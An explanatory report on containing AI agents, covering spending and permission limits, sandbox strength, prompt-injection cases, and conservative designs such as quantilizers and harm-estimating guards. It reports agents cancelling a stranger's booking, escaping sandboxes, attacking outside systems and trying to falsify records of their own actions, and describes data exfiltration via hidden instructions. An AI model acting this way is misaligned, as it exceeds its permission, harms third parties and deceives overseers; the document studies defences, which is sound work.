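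Greater reliability can leave a user worse off if it leads them to trust an agent with more money. Suppose a booking agent goes wrong once in 1,000 uses and controls a card with £50 on it. The expected loss is at most 5p per use. A new version goes wrong only once in 10,000 uses, so the user gives it access to an account that holds £5,000. The expected loss is now up to 50p per use, ten times as much.

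When you can't predict what an agent will do, it is usually easier to limit the damage than the chance of failure. Estimates of that chance come from tests, which may not resemble real use, and the model may detect that it is being tested. If an agent pays with a card that holds £50 and has no overdraft, it can't spend more than £50, even if it fails every time. But the limit has to cover all the agents together, because a company that gave 1,200 agents £50 each could lose £60,000.

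### Money, time and actions that nobody can undo

A spending limit needs to cap the total as well as each payment, because an agent allowed to pay up to £50 at a time can spend £5,000 in 100 payments. A spending limit also doesn't prevent harm that involves no spending, such as cancelling a stranger's reservation.

Time limits, such as a credential that expires after an hour, also hold whatever the agent is doing. OpenAI's agents ran for days in July, and a shorter limit would have given each of them less time to explore. But they left messages and files for one another, so ending one agent's run would not necessarily have ended the work.

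A developer can also limit how many requests an agent makes, which makes it harder for the agent to get past a barrier by trying many different approaches. If one in 1,000 such attempts succeeds, an agent limited to ten has about a 1% chance of getting through.

The simplest limit on an action that nobody can undo is to withhold it from the agent. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has a setting that lets it read and change the files in a folder but not delete them. A developer could also delay each cancellation by ten minutes so that the user can stop it, or require a second person's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder compare a two-key requirement to a bank's safe-deposit box, which one dishonest or careless person can't open alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that agents ask for confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

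It isn't always obvious which actions can't be undone. A user whose agent cancels their class booking can book again if the class has free places, but may lose the place permanently if there is a waiting list.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended that organisations set explicit limits on what agents do autonomously and have a way to halt them. Halting an agent doesn't undo actions it has already taken.

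### A booking agent's permissions

The table lists the permissions a booking agent might have, the worst outcome each one makes possible, and what the user would lose without it.

| Permission | What it makes possible at worst | What the user loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| View the gym's timetable | The agent sends so many requests that the site slows down | Nearly everything, since the agent can't find a class |
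| Log in to the user's gym account | It cancels all the user's bookings, and other people's if the gym's software is faulty | The user has to make every booking |
| Pay by card | It spends up to the card's limit | The agent can book only classes that need no payment |
| Read the user's calendar | It reveals medical or other private appointments | The user has to check for clashes |
| Read and send email | It deceives people in the user's name or passes on private messages | The agent can't ask the gym about a place |
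| Use the whole internet | It acts against strangers' systems, or follows hostile instructions on a web page | It can't look for classes elsewhere |
| Write and run programs | It does any of the above thousands of times | Very little, for ordinary bookings |
| Act without asking | It does any of the above before anyone notices | The user can't leave it to work overnight |

This user loses almost nothing if the agent can't write programs, though a coding agent would be useless without that ability. Several of the other permissions can be narrowed and still keep most of their value. The card can be prepaid with £50 on it, the calendar can show only when the user is busy, and the agent can be allowed to email only the gym.

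Organisations often grant agents permissions that are too broad at the design stage, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. Its examples include a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

The worst case for one permission also depends on the others. An agent that can read a private calendar can't reveal it without some way to send information out. The Frontier Model Forum's brief discusses a combination that the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three might read a stranger's email, follow instructions hidden in it and send the stranger the user's private messages.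 One proposal is never to let an agent have all three at once.

That rule helps against outside attackers, but it would not have prevented the cancellation that Andrew Bird's agent reported. The agent needed only the ability to make changes in the gym's booking system. It did not need private data or instructions from a stranger.

### Harm from permitted actions

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, uses the gym incident to distinguish what an agent can reach from what it has authority to do there. CoSAI (2026) points out that Bird's agent stayed within its access, which covered the booking software's cancel function, but nothing limited whose booking it could cancel. CoSAI recommends that permissions specify who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions. If an agent hands work to another agent, the second should never receive more authority than the first.

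This idea is also old. Saltzer and Schroeder's first example is a human reservation agent at an airline, who may cancel a reservation only if he can supply the passenger's name.

CoSAI says that no isolation boundary would have stopped the cancellation. That is true if the sandbox lets the agent change gym bookings, but a sandbox that only let it read the timetable would have prevented the cancellation.

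More precise permissions would still leave the agent many ways to do harm. An agent that can change only its user's bookings can cancel a class the user wanted. If it may email only the gym, it can still lie to the front desk, because limiting its recipients doesn't restrict what it writes.

The Australian guidance describes an agent that installs software updates and has permission to write almost anywhere on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. A narrower permission would prevent this, and the guidance recommends that agents have no write access to logs. But nobody can restrict an agent's permission to send email in a way that blocks only lies.

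Access limits cap the harm an agent can do. How much harm it does within that cap depends on its behaviour and on other people's systems.

### Being told and being unable

A user can tell an agent not to spend more than £50 or give it a card with only £50 on it. The agent can ignore the instruction, but it can't spend more than the card holds. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a scoring system published in March 2026, sorts limits like these into five levels of strength. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* explains the levels. Its writer is the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. The spending examples in this table are invented.

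| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The agent has the card details and no instructions about spending |
| 1 | The agent's cooperation | The agent has instructions not to spend more than £50 |
| 2 | Software that the agent can't bypass from inside but an operator can reconfigure | A payment program refuses to pay more than £50 |
| 3 | The core of the operating system, with no way to undo the restriction once it applies | The operating system blocks every connection to payment services |
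| 4 | The absence of the resource | The sandbox contains no card details and has no network connection |

Anthropic similarly distinguishes training, instructions and filters, which affect what a model tends to do, from the environment around it, which determines what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum calls the first kind of control probabilistic and the second deterministic. A deterministic control applies the same rule no matter how persuasive the agent's reasons are.

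Anthropic's own figures show why it doesn't rely on the model alone. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, a single attempt to take over Claude Opus 4.7 with hostile instructions succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the success rate was 5–6%.

In another test, an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that included a request to send credentials outside the company. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request seemed to come from the user, so Anthropic's filters had nothing unusual to detect. Either blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented this, however the model interpreted the request.

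Instructions are still useful, since OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems far less often once they had the company's usual product software and standing instructions. But a less frequent failure can still happen and do just as much damage.

Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend a mixture of controls, though their emphasis differs somewhat. Anthropic recommends containing the agent first and then influencing its behaviour. The forum warns that deterministic controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well, so developers may want to add probabilistic ones. Because Anthropic helped to found the forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two organisations were unconnected.

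The taxonomy's scale rates the kind of enforcement, so a high score doesn't mean the enforcement is free of faults. Each of seven parts of a sandbox gets its own score, including its network connection, its files and its handling of credentials. One product scores 4 for separating the agent from the computer it runs on, but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read them freely. The taxonomy's author warns that strong isolation gives a false sense of security when the network is open and the agent can read credentials.

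Coder's chief executive tried to score the sandbox that OpenAI used in July. He gave its network boundary a 2, but couldn't score several other parts because OpenAI had not described them publicly. He argues that the attack would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox, which is plausible, but he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. He acknowledges that nearly all the taxonomy's scores for commercial products come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. He also notes that the taxonomy has no score for what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly a person finds out.

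### What weakens the limits

Even a barrier that the agent has no permission to change can contain mistakes. Anthropic found that well-established isolation software held up and that failures occurred in the parts it had built itself. In one case, Claude Cowork had a list of approved internet destinations, including an Anthropic service it needed to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's files to an attacker through that service, even though the sandbox enforced its list correctly. Anthropic concluded that approving a destination also permits everything an agent can do there, and it narrowed the permission.

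Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping protective software small and simple because ordinary use doesn't reveal flaws that allow unwanted access. People have to inspect the software itself, which they can do thoroughly only if there isn't much of it. CoSAI says developers should test each limit before an agent runs. Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor what Cowork was doing inside its virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent separate from the real one.

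Services that several agents share weaken the limits between them. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to share as little as possible, because anything that several users depend on may carry information from one to another. OpenAI's package service carried information between agents in this way in July. Giving each agent its own copy of the service would have closed that route, but it would have required running many more copies.

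Human approval fails as a limit when people approve requests without checking them carefully. Claude Code originally asked its users before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, and they approved about 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also found that the more requests people saw, the less attention they paid to each. The Frontier Model Forum warns that clicking through such requests may create an "illusion of oversight".

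Tighter containment can reduce how often an agent asks for permission. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox where it could work freely in one folder but had no network access by default, permission requests fell by 84%. The stricter limit made the agent more useful because it could work longer without interruption.

Anthropic also built a mode in which an AI classifier approves commands in the user's place. The classifier catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent issued 1,000 commands and 20 of them were overeager, the classifier would let through about three of the 20 and block about four harmless ones. So Anthropic treats it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

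The last weakness is commercial pressure to widen access. Anthropic writes that the disadvantages of not using agents have grown so much that they now strongly favour adoption, provided that companies can make the products safe. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits if customers agree. It doesn't always give in to this pressure. In April 2026, it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview because the potential damage was too great. But it expects broader release of similarly capable models to become appropriate as defences improve.

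The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and its partner agencies are much more cautious. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. After the gym incident, ASD gave individuals similar advice. This advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's routine use of agents that could take down one of its internal services.

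Customers also widen access for convenience. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the power to alter contracts and approve payments, which nobody had decided the tool should have.

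The agencies recommend starting with narrow access, widening it in stages and taking it back after failures. They also say that agents should never be able to change their own permissions. But a limit looks less necessary with each month that passes without a failure. After 100 bookings without a problem, a user may want to replace the prepaid card with a bank account. By the rule of three, the agent could still be failing in up to 3% of bookings, and each failure would now put the whole account at risk.

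## Can an agent be designed to avoid actions nobody has thought of?

An agent with limited access can still do harm through the actions it is allowed, for example by lying in an email to the gym. Several researchers have therefore tried to change how the agent chooses its actions, so that it tends to avoid harmful ones even if nobody has described them.

### Picking from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer in a 2016 paper. It starts from a base distribution, a set of possible actions with a probability for each. People should be fairly happy to trust an action drawn from this distribution. For example, it might describe what human assistants do when a client asks for a place in a class. The agent ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction, *q*, so if *q* is 0.1, it picks from the best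 10%. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the result as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximises its goal.

Suppose one assistant in 100,000 would cancel a stranger's booking to get a client into a full class. If that works better than anything else, a maximising agent does it every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best 10% of assistants' ideas may also rank it first but will rarely pick it, because most of those ideas are ordinary, such as phoning the gym when bookings open.

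A short calculation gives the limit. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Actions below the cut-off get a probability of zero. Those above it keep their relative probabilities, but these now have to add up to 1 instead of *q*, so each is divided by *q*. An action exactly at the cut-off gets at most that much. For every action, therefore,

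*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If *c* is 1 for a disaster and 0 for anything else, expected harm is the chance of a disaster. For example, if the base distribution leads to disaster once in 100,000 choices and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer's chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000 per choice.

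The inequality holds for every possible measure of harm, so nobody has to know what *c* is. Taylor also showed that no other rule serves the goal better while keeping to the same limit. But the limit is relative to the base distribution, and it loosens as the agent becomes more selective. In this example, the limit at *q* = 0.00001 is 100%, so it doesn't constrain the agent.

### Why many small choices are a problem

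The calculation covers a single choice, but an agent makes many. Suppose a disaster requires five particular actions in a row, and a person would take each of them one time in ten, causing the disaster once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 can raise the probability of each action by a factor of ten, from 10% to 100%. If it chooses each action separately, it may cause the disaster every time. Over *n* steps, the factor 1/*q* becomes (1/*q*)^*n*.

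The agent could instead pick a whole plan from the best tenth of human plans, which keeps the factor at ten. But it would then make only one selection, so it might do little better than the people it learned from. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to problems with many steps and gives an efficient way to calculate what the agent should do. It assumes, roughly, that the harm from each step does not depend on the other steps, and this assumption fails for a five-step disaster.

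Another difficulty is finding a suitable base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to taking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The apple is probably fine, even though nobody has inspected it. But designers need a reason to think that most actions in the base distribution are safe. For booking a class, the actions of human assistants are a reasonable choice. A suitable distribution is much harder to find for a coding agent that works for days alongside a thousand others, because people have never done that job.

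MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. In the base distribution, the good may offset the harm, but a quantilizer can multiply the harm by ten without multiplying the good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes this condition precise: the guarantee requires a limit on how far the agent's score can underestimate an action's true value.

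Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulations where the score differed from what the designer wanted:

- A car had to reach a finish line, but its score rewarded it for being further to the right.
- A one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but its score rewarded it for leaning forwards.
- A pinball player had to score highly without trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that its score did not penalise.

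People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations of each task. Agents that maximised the score gamed it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat agents that imitated the demonstrations at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theory offers a guarantee only for pinball, so the quantilizers' success did not follow the theory closely.

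Developers may also be unwilling to accept the loss of performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects this loss to outweigh the benefit of optimising less strongly, because doing so restricts all of an agent's planning, good and bad. It describes a more selective restriction, which is to train agents without rewarding them for outcomes beyond a short time horizon. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) combined this with feedback from an overseer who approves or disapproves of each step, and found that it can prevent language-model agents from learning shortcuts that earn reward only after several steps. This addresses the five-step problem more directly than quantilizing does, but it depends on the overseer recognising a bad step.

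### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, proposed an agent that is cautious because it allows for its beliefs about the world being wrong, rather than because it stays close to what people do, as a quantilizer does. The agent weights many world models, each of which predicts the results of its actions, by how well they fit the evidence. It takes the most likely models until their combined weight exceeds a set level, β, and then looks for the plan whose worst result among those models is best.

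An invented example shows how β changes the decision. The last two columns give the reward, between 0 and 1, that each model predicts.

| World model | Weight | Cancel a stranger's place | Join the waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gym does not mind | 90% | 1 | 0.4 |
| The gym bans anyone who cancels another member's place | 8% | 0 | 0.4 |
| The gym bans anyone who uses an agent at all | 2% | 0 | 0 |

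An ordinary agent would compare the averages, 0.9 for cancelling and about 0.39 for waiting, and cancel. A pessimistic agent with β set at 80% would do the same, because the first model's probability alone exceeds that level. With β at 95%, it must also consider the second model. Across the two, the worst result of cancelling is 0 and the worst result of waiting is 0.4, so it waits.

At 99%, the agent also has to include the third model, and both plans have a worst result of 0. It then asks a mentor, either a person or a program already known to be safe, to choose the next action. It also asks when it estimates that the mentor might do considerably better.

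The main theorem concerns any event *E* that has not happened before, provided that it is simple enough for the agent's world models to detect. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β)/(*c w*),

the agent never causes *E* for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action. Here *w* is the weight that the agent gave at the start to the correct model of the world. The other number, *c*, belongs to an imaginary copy of the correct model, in which everything is the same until *E* happens and the reward is zero for ever afterwards. It is the weight of the copy divided by the weight of the correct model.

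The proof relies on that copy, which makes the same predictions as the correct model until *E* happens, so no evidence before then can count against one and not the other. If β is high enough, the copy always stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes *E* therefore has a worst result of zero, and the agent picks a different plan or asks the mentor. Nobody has to write the copy or even think of *E*, because the agent's set of models is large enough to already contain such a copy.

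Of these proposals, this one comes closest to answering this section's question, but its theorem requires the agent to be extremely cautious. Suppose *w* is 1% and *c* is one in 1,000. For the agent to be 99% certain not to cause *E*, β has to be 99.99999%. Such an agent takes many unlikely worlds seriously, including some in which an ordinary booking ends in catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor and almost stops asking for help, but they cannot say how long this takes. They also mention earlier experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

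The protection also covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once the mentor has let something happen, the theorem no longer applies if the agent repeats it. It treats harmful and welcome events alike. The agent is unlikely to do anything that the mentor would never do, which would rule out many good new ideas as well as bad ones. It can still improve on its mentor in some ways. If a mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads brings twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more often.

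Nobody can run the agent as defined. Its set of models might include every world that a computer program can simulate. It would have to adjust the weight of each model after every observation, then find the plan whose worst-case result is best over an unlimited future. Cohen and Hutter accept that the agent is practical only for very simple sets of models, though they hope that approximations will keep the benefits. But an approximation might lose them, because an obvious way to save computation is to drop the least likely models, which may include the copy that the proof depends on.

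### A guard that estimates harm

Caution can also be built into a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied a guard that blocks an action if a cautious estimate of its chance of harm exceeds a threshold. The guard would act as the verifier in the guaranteed safe AI approach, but it would use a set of competing theories instead of one world model.

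The idea can be explained with a committee whose members each have a theory about the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions, a majority can outvote the member who correctly predicts harm. Following whoever predicts the most harm would be safer, but then one member with a wild theory could block every action. The guard therefore considers only the members whose theories are still plausible, and follows the prediction of the one who expects the most harm.

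A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 8% and 2%, and give a 1%, 90% and 100% chance that cancelling a booking will cost a stranger their place. The weighted average is about 10%. If α is 5%, the second theory is plausible because it has about 8.2% of the combined weight of the first two. The third is not, because it has only 2% of the combined weight of all three. The cautious estimate is 90%. If the threshold for blocking an action is 20%, a guard that used the average would allow the cancellation, while the cautious guard would block it.

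The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate. This requires α to be less than δ times the correct theory's starting weight. If that weight was 8%, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.4%, much stricter than the 5% in the example. The guard then has to consider far more theories, and some will predict harm from almost anything.

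Bengio and colleagues saw this in a small simulation. An agent chose from ten actions for up to 25 steps and earned rewards, but if a single reward went above a certain level, the system "exploded" and the run ended. Over 10,000 runs, a guard with a very low α prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guard rarely intervened and explosions were common. At values in between, the cautious guard did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than one that used the average.

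Even a guard using the correct theory could fail badly if its threshold for blocking actions was too high. If it allowed 25 actions that each had a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one causing harm would be about 93%, so the guard also needs a limit on the total risk of a run.

The researchers list six open problems. Some concern the computing needed to weigh so many theories and find the cautious one. Another is that a practical guard would only approximate these calculations, and an agent might learn to find actions that the guard wrongly rates as safe. The researchers also say that the theory that harm has occurred is hard to tell apart from the theory that someone has recorded harm, because the two make the same predictions until the records are wrong. Wrong records no longer look like a remote possibility after July, when OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of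 their own actions.

Bengio has continued this work at LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with several of the same colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" as a safer path than building ever more capable agents. According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, assistants trained to please people can acquire goals that nobody intended. The core of Scientist AI is a model called the Predictor, which LawZero trains only to describe the world accurately, never to act.

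LawZero has since set out a formal safety case for the design, arguing that accuracy and safety reinforce each other because the honesty that makes the predictions useful also makes deception extremely unlikely. LawZero wants to use the system to monitor other companies' AI and block actions that may cause harm. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a tool that companies could attach to their existing models.

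When one ordinary language model checks another, both may have learned to produce whatever looks good. An honest guard would avoid that weakness, but it could still lack relevant facts, such as that the gym's software is missing a check. Whether it blocked a cancellation would depend on how much weight it gave to the possibility of a fault, so there would still be a trade-off between missing harm and blocking harmless actions.

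### Charging for side effects

The three proposals so far need a trusted base distribution or a set of models that includes the truth. Turner and colleagues tried to do without either in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). Their agent pursues its main goal but is penalized for any action that changes how well it could pursue other "auxiliary" goals, which it never has to achieve. They hope that an action with large effects on many different goals probably also affects something people care about, even if nobody included it in the main goal.

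Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s*, and let *a*₀ be a harmless default, such as doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|.

The agent divides this by a measure of scale, such as the total of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀), multiplies the result by a number λ and subtracts the product from the reward. A higher λ makes the agent more cautious. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from acquiring new powers just in case they are useful.

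Suppose a booking agent has three auxiliary goals: booking a yoga class, buying a birthday present and sending an email. If it does nothing, it could achieve each to a level of 10. If it spends its whole £50 on a private Pilates lesson, the levels fall to 2, 0 and 10. The penalty is the sum of the changes, 8 + 10 + 0 = 18, divided by the original total of 30, which gives 0.6. If the lesson earns a reward of 1 and the penalty's weight, λ, is 2, the agent's score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it does nothing, even though nobody told it not to spend all the money.

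However, cancelling a stranger's place leaves all three levels at 10, so the penalty is zero and the agent cancels. The formula measures what the agent could still do, which the stranger's loss barely affects. Adding an auxiliary goal such as "get this stranger into the class" would produce a penalty, but a designer who had thought of that could have protected other members' bookings directly. A large and varied set of auxiliary goals might include such a goal by luck.

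The default can also be harmful, for example when the agent has given up its user's old place but not yet secured a new one. The formula may then penalise the action that would fix the problem.

Calculating every *Q*ᵢ exactly is feasible in a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares, but not for an agent on the open internet. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), claims that the method scales to more complex environments. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) point out that the original method also offers no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do something undesirable.

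### A penalty tested on language models

Overman and Bayati adapted the penalty for language-model agents. They replaced the *Q*ᵢ with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller and weaker models. An action incurs a penalty if the overseers score it very differently from a safe default. They also let λ change as the agent works:

λ_new = λ_old + η × (loss − target).

The loss is 1 if the last action did harm and 0 if it did not. The target is the rate of harm the user will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment to λ. A harmful action raises λ, and a harmless one lowers it slightly. The average loss provably ends up at or below the target, even if an opponent chooses the situations the agent faces. The proof assumes that the default action is always safe and that the overseers' scores always distinguish it from the alternatives.

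Their main test on sequences of decisions used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, chose among about five actions at each step. Five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 each scored the actions for one concern, such as harm or honesty. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. It counts only violations that the agent could have avoided by choosing differently.

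| Setting | Rate of avoidable violations | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

With a target of 15%, the agent committed far fewer violations and earned about the same reward. At 5%, it earned 27% less than without oversight and not much more than an agent that always took the safest action. In a separate test on software tasks, where the researchers sometimes instructed the agent to do harm, the rate of harm again stayed near the target, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

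This is evidence that a side-effect penalty can restrain a recent language model, whereas the experiments described above for quantilizers and the Bayesian guard used a car, a hopping robot, a pinball table and a ten-way choice, and Cohen and Hutter's case for pessimism is purely mathematical. But the games the language model played offered a short list of actions, while a real agent can write its own programs. Overman and Bayati also accept that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average over many actions.

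The guarantee is also loose over short runs. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the agent always takes the default once λ reaches 0.8, a 5% target guarantees only that the rate stays below 14% over the first 100 steps. The measured rate was 6.2%, well below that limit.

More importantly for actions nobody has thought of, the test used violations that people had already defined, which the benchmark sorts into 13 categories. Separate runs of Sonnet 4.5 judged which actions fell into each category, and those judgements determined both the safe default and the loss after each step. An unfamiliar kind of harm might still worry the overseers, but λ rises only after the harm is recognised. If a booking agent cancelled a stranger's place and nobody noticed, the method would record a harmless step and make the agent slightly less cautious.

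## Is this an engineering problem that can be solved?

All the methods described so far leave some risk, and people who have studied the same incidents disagree about how much that matters. Some think the incidents were ordinary mistakes that competent companies can stop making. Others expect the methods to fail once agents are capable enough for a failure to be disastrous. They disagree partly about facts and partly because people use the word "solved" in at least three senses.

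### What would count as solved?

- **A guarantee** means that the failure cannot happen. No program can give correct guarantees about every other program, but people can sometimes prove that one piece of software enforces one rule.
- **An accepted risk** means that the failure can happen, but so rarely that society puts up with it. Airliners occasionally crash, and people still fly because the rate is low and regulators check that it stays low.
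- **A contest kept under control** means that failures never stop, but defenders repair weaknesses fast enough to keep the losses tolerable. Computer security works like this. Banks lose money to fraud every year, and software companies keep publishing repairs.

A gym whose members book classes through AI agents might want a different kind of solution for each of its problems. It could guarantee that nobody cancels another member's place, provided its software always correctly checks who is making the request. It could accept that agents sometimes book the wrong day. And it would probably have to keep changing its limits on agents that try to grab places in popular classes, since they would try to get around each new one.

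The evidence needed also differs. A guarantee requires a proof, while an accepted risk requires a measured failure rate and somebody with the authority to decide that it is low enough. In a contest between attackers and defenders, people have to monitor whether repairs keep up with attacks, even after a quiet year, because the attackers may be better the next.

### Preventable mistakes

Many security specialists said after the summer's incidents that AI companies had neglected things they already knew how to do. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* quotes Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, calling the incidents "preventable security mistakes" and not "autonomous rebellion". Ram Varadarajan, who runs Acalvio, told Axios that if a safety test depends entirely on the test environment staying secure, the weak point is the environment and not the model.

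People with experience of AI testing agree. Joshua Saxe founded the team at Meta that measures the cyber abilities of its most advanced models, and has since co-founded a security company. In ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* he says the industry knew that agents could break out and did not take the basic measures to prevent it. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that his research group published a paper in 2025 on making sandboxes harder to escape. Some people still dismissed such work at the time as a defence against science fiction, according to the Gazette's article *When AI goes rogue* (2026).

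OpenAI's response in early July is good evidence for this view. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, writes that after the package service crashed, the company rebuilt it but did not patch a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks. He calls the repair a "band-aid". Installing published fixes promptly is among the most basic security advice.

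The security researcher Thomas Ptacek went further, saying that even a freely available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could have escaped such a sandbox and broken into most networks (quoted in Willison, 2026). He thought the episode was surprising only to people who assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder than they were. But he was writing the day after OpenAI announced the incident, before the company's full report. The agents also used previously unknown flaws, which quick patching does not remove.

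A company has to prevent every incident, which is hard even if each one is preventable. Suppose a test needs 30 well-known precautions, and staff get each one right 98% of the time. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%, even though the staff are competent. Aviation deals with this through checklists, second checks and near-miss reporting, so a company that wants to apply known practice needs procedures like these as well as the right software.

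David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on its major launches, resigned in October and made a similar argument. In an essay quoted in Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson writes that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and that particular rules or laws won't fix this without a change in the companies' culture. Zvi describes Robinson's worries as mundane, not mainly about human extinction.

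Most people in this group use "solved" to mean a contest kept under control. They claim that a well-run company would have avoided these breaches, not that it would never have one. That is a strong argument about blame, but we can conclude much less from it about agents that are better at finding flaws than those of July.

### A technology like others

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a more general reason for optimism in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and think people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They returned to the subject in September 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*.

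They distinguish alignment, which changes the model itself, from control, which restricts and supervises it from outside. They agree with the security specialists that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they reject the idea that control is just a matter of applying 30-year-old security methods. They consider it an unsolved problem and think it will keep pace with agents only if companies and governments invest in it. They ask for research into better methods, tools that put existing research to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do.

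Narayanan and Kapoor also see a contest, and they are "cautiously optimistic" about it. They think an extra pound would do more good spent on control than on alignment, because companies have neglected control. Ajeya Cotra, by contrast, thinks companies have to remove agents' motive to cheat. The two recommendations conflict less than they appear to, because a field can need alignment in the long run and still get more from spending the next pound on control, which it has barely tried.

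Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the endless range of things a rogue agent might do makes it automatically catastrophic. They would identify specific risks, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, and build defences against each. If hospitals and power companies are hard to break into, it matters less which agent tries or why. With this approach, nobody has to list every way an agent might fail, but somebody still has to list what needs defending. Before this summer, few people would have included a Pilates waiting list or an old German wiki.

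They also admit that their 2025 essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies are developing and testing a model, and that it was too confident companies would take basic precautions. They say it also underestimated how uneven progress could be, with abilities in one field, such as hacking, improving much faster than the rest. These concessions are significant because the forecast that people will keep control of the technology by ordinary means depends heavily on people using those means.

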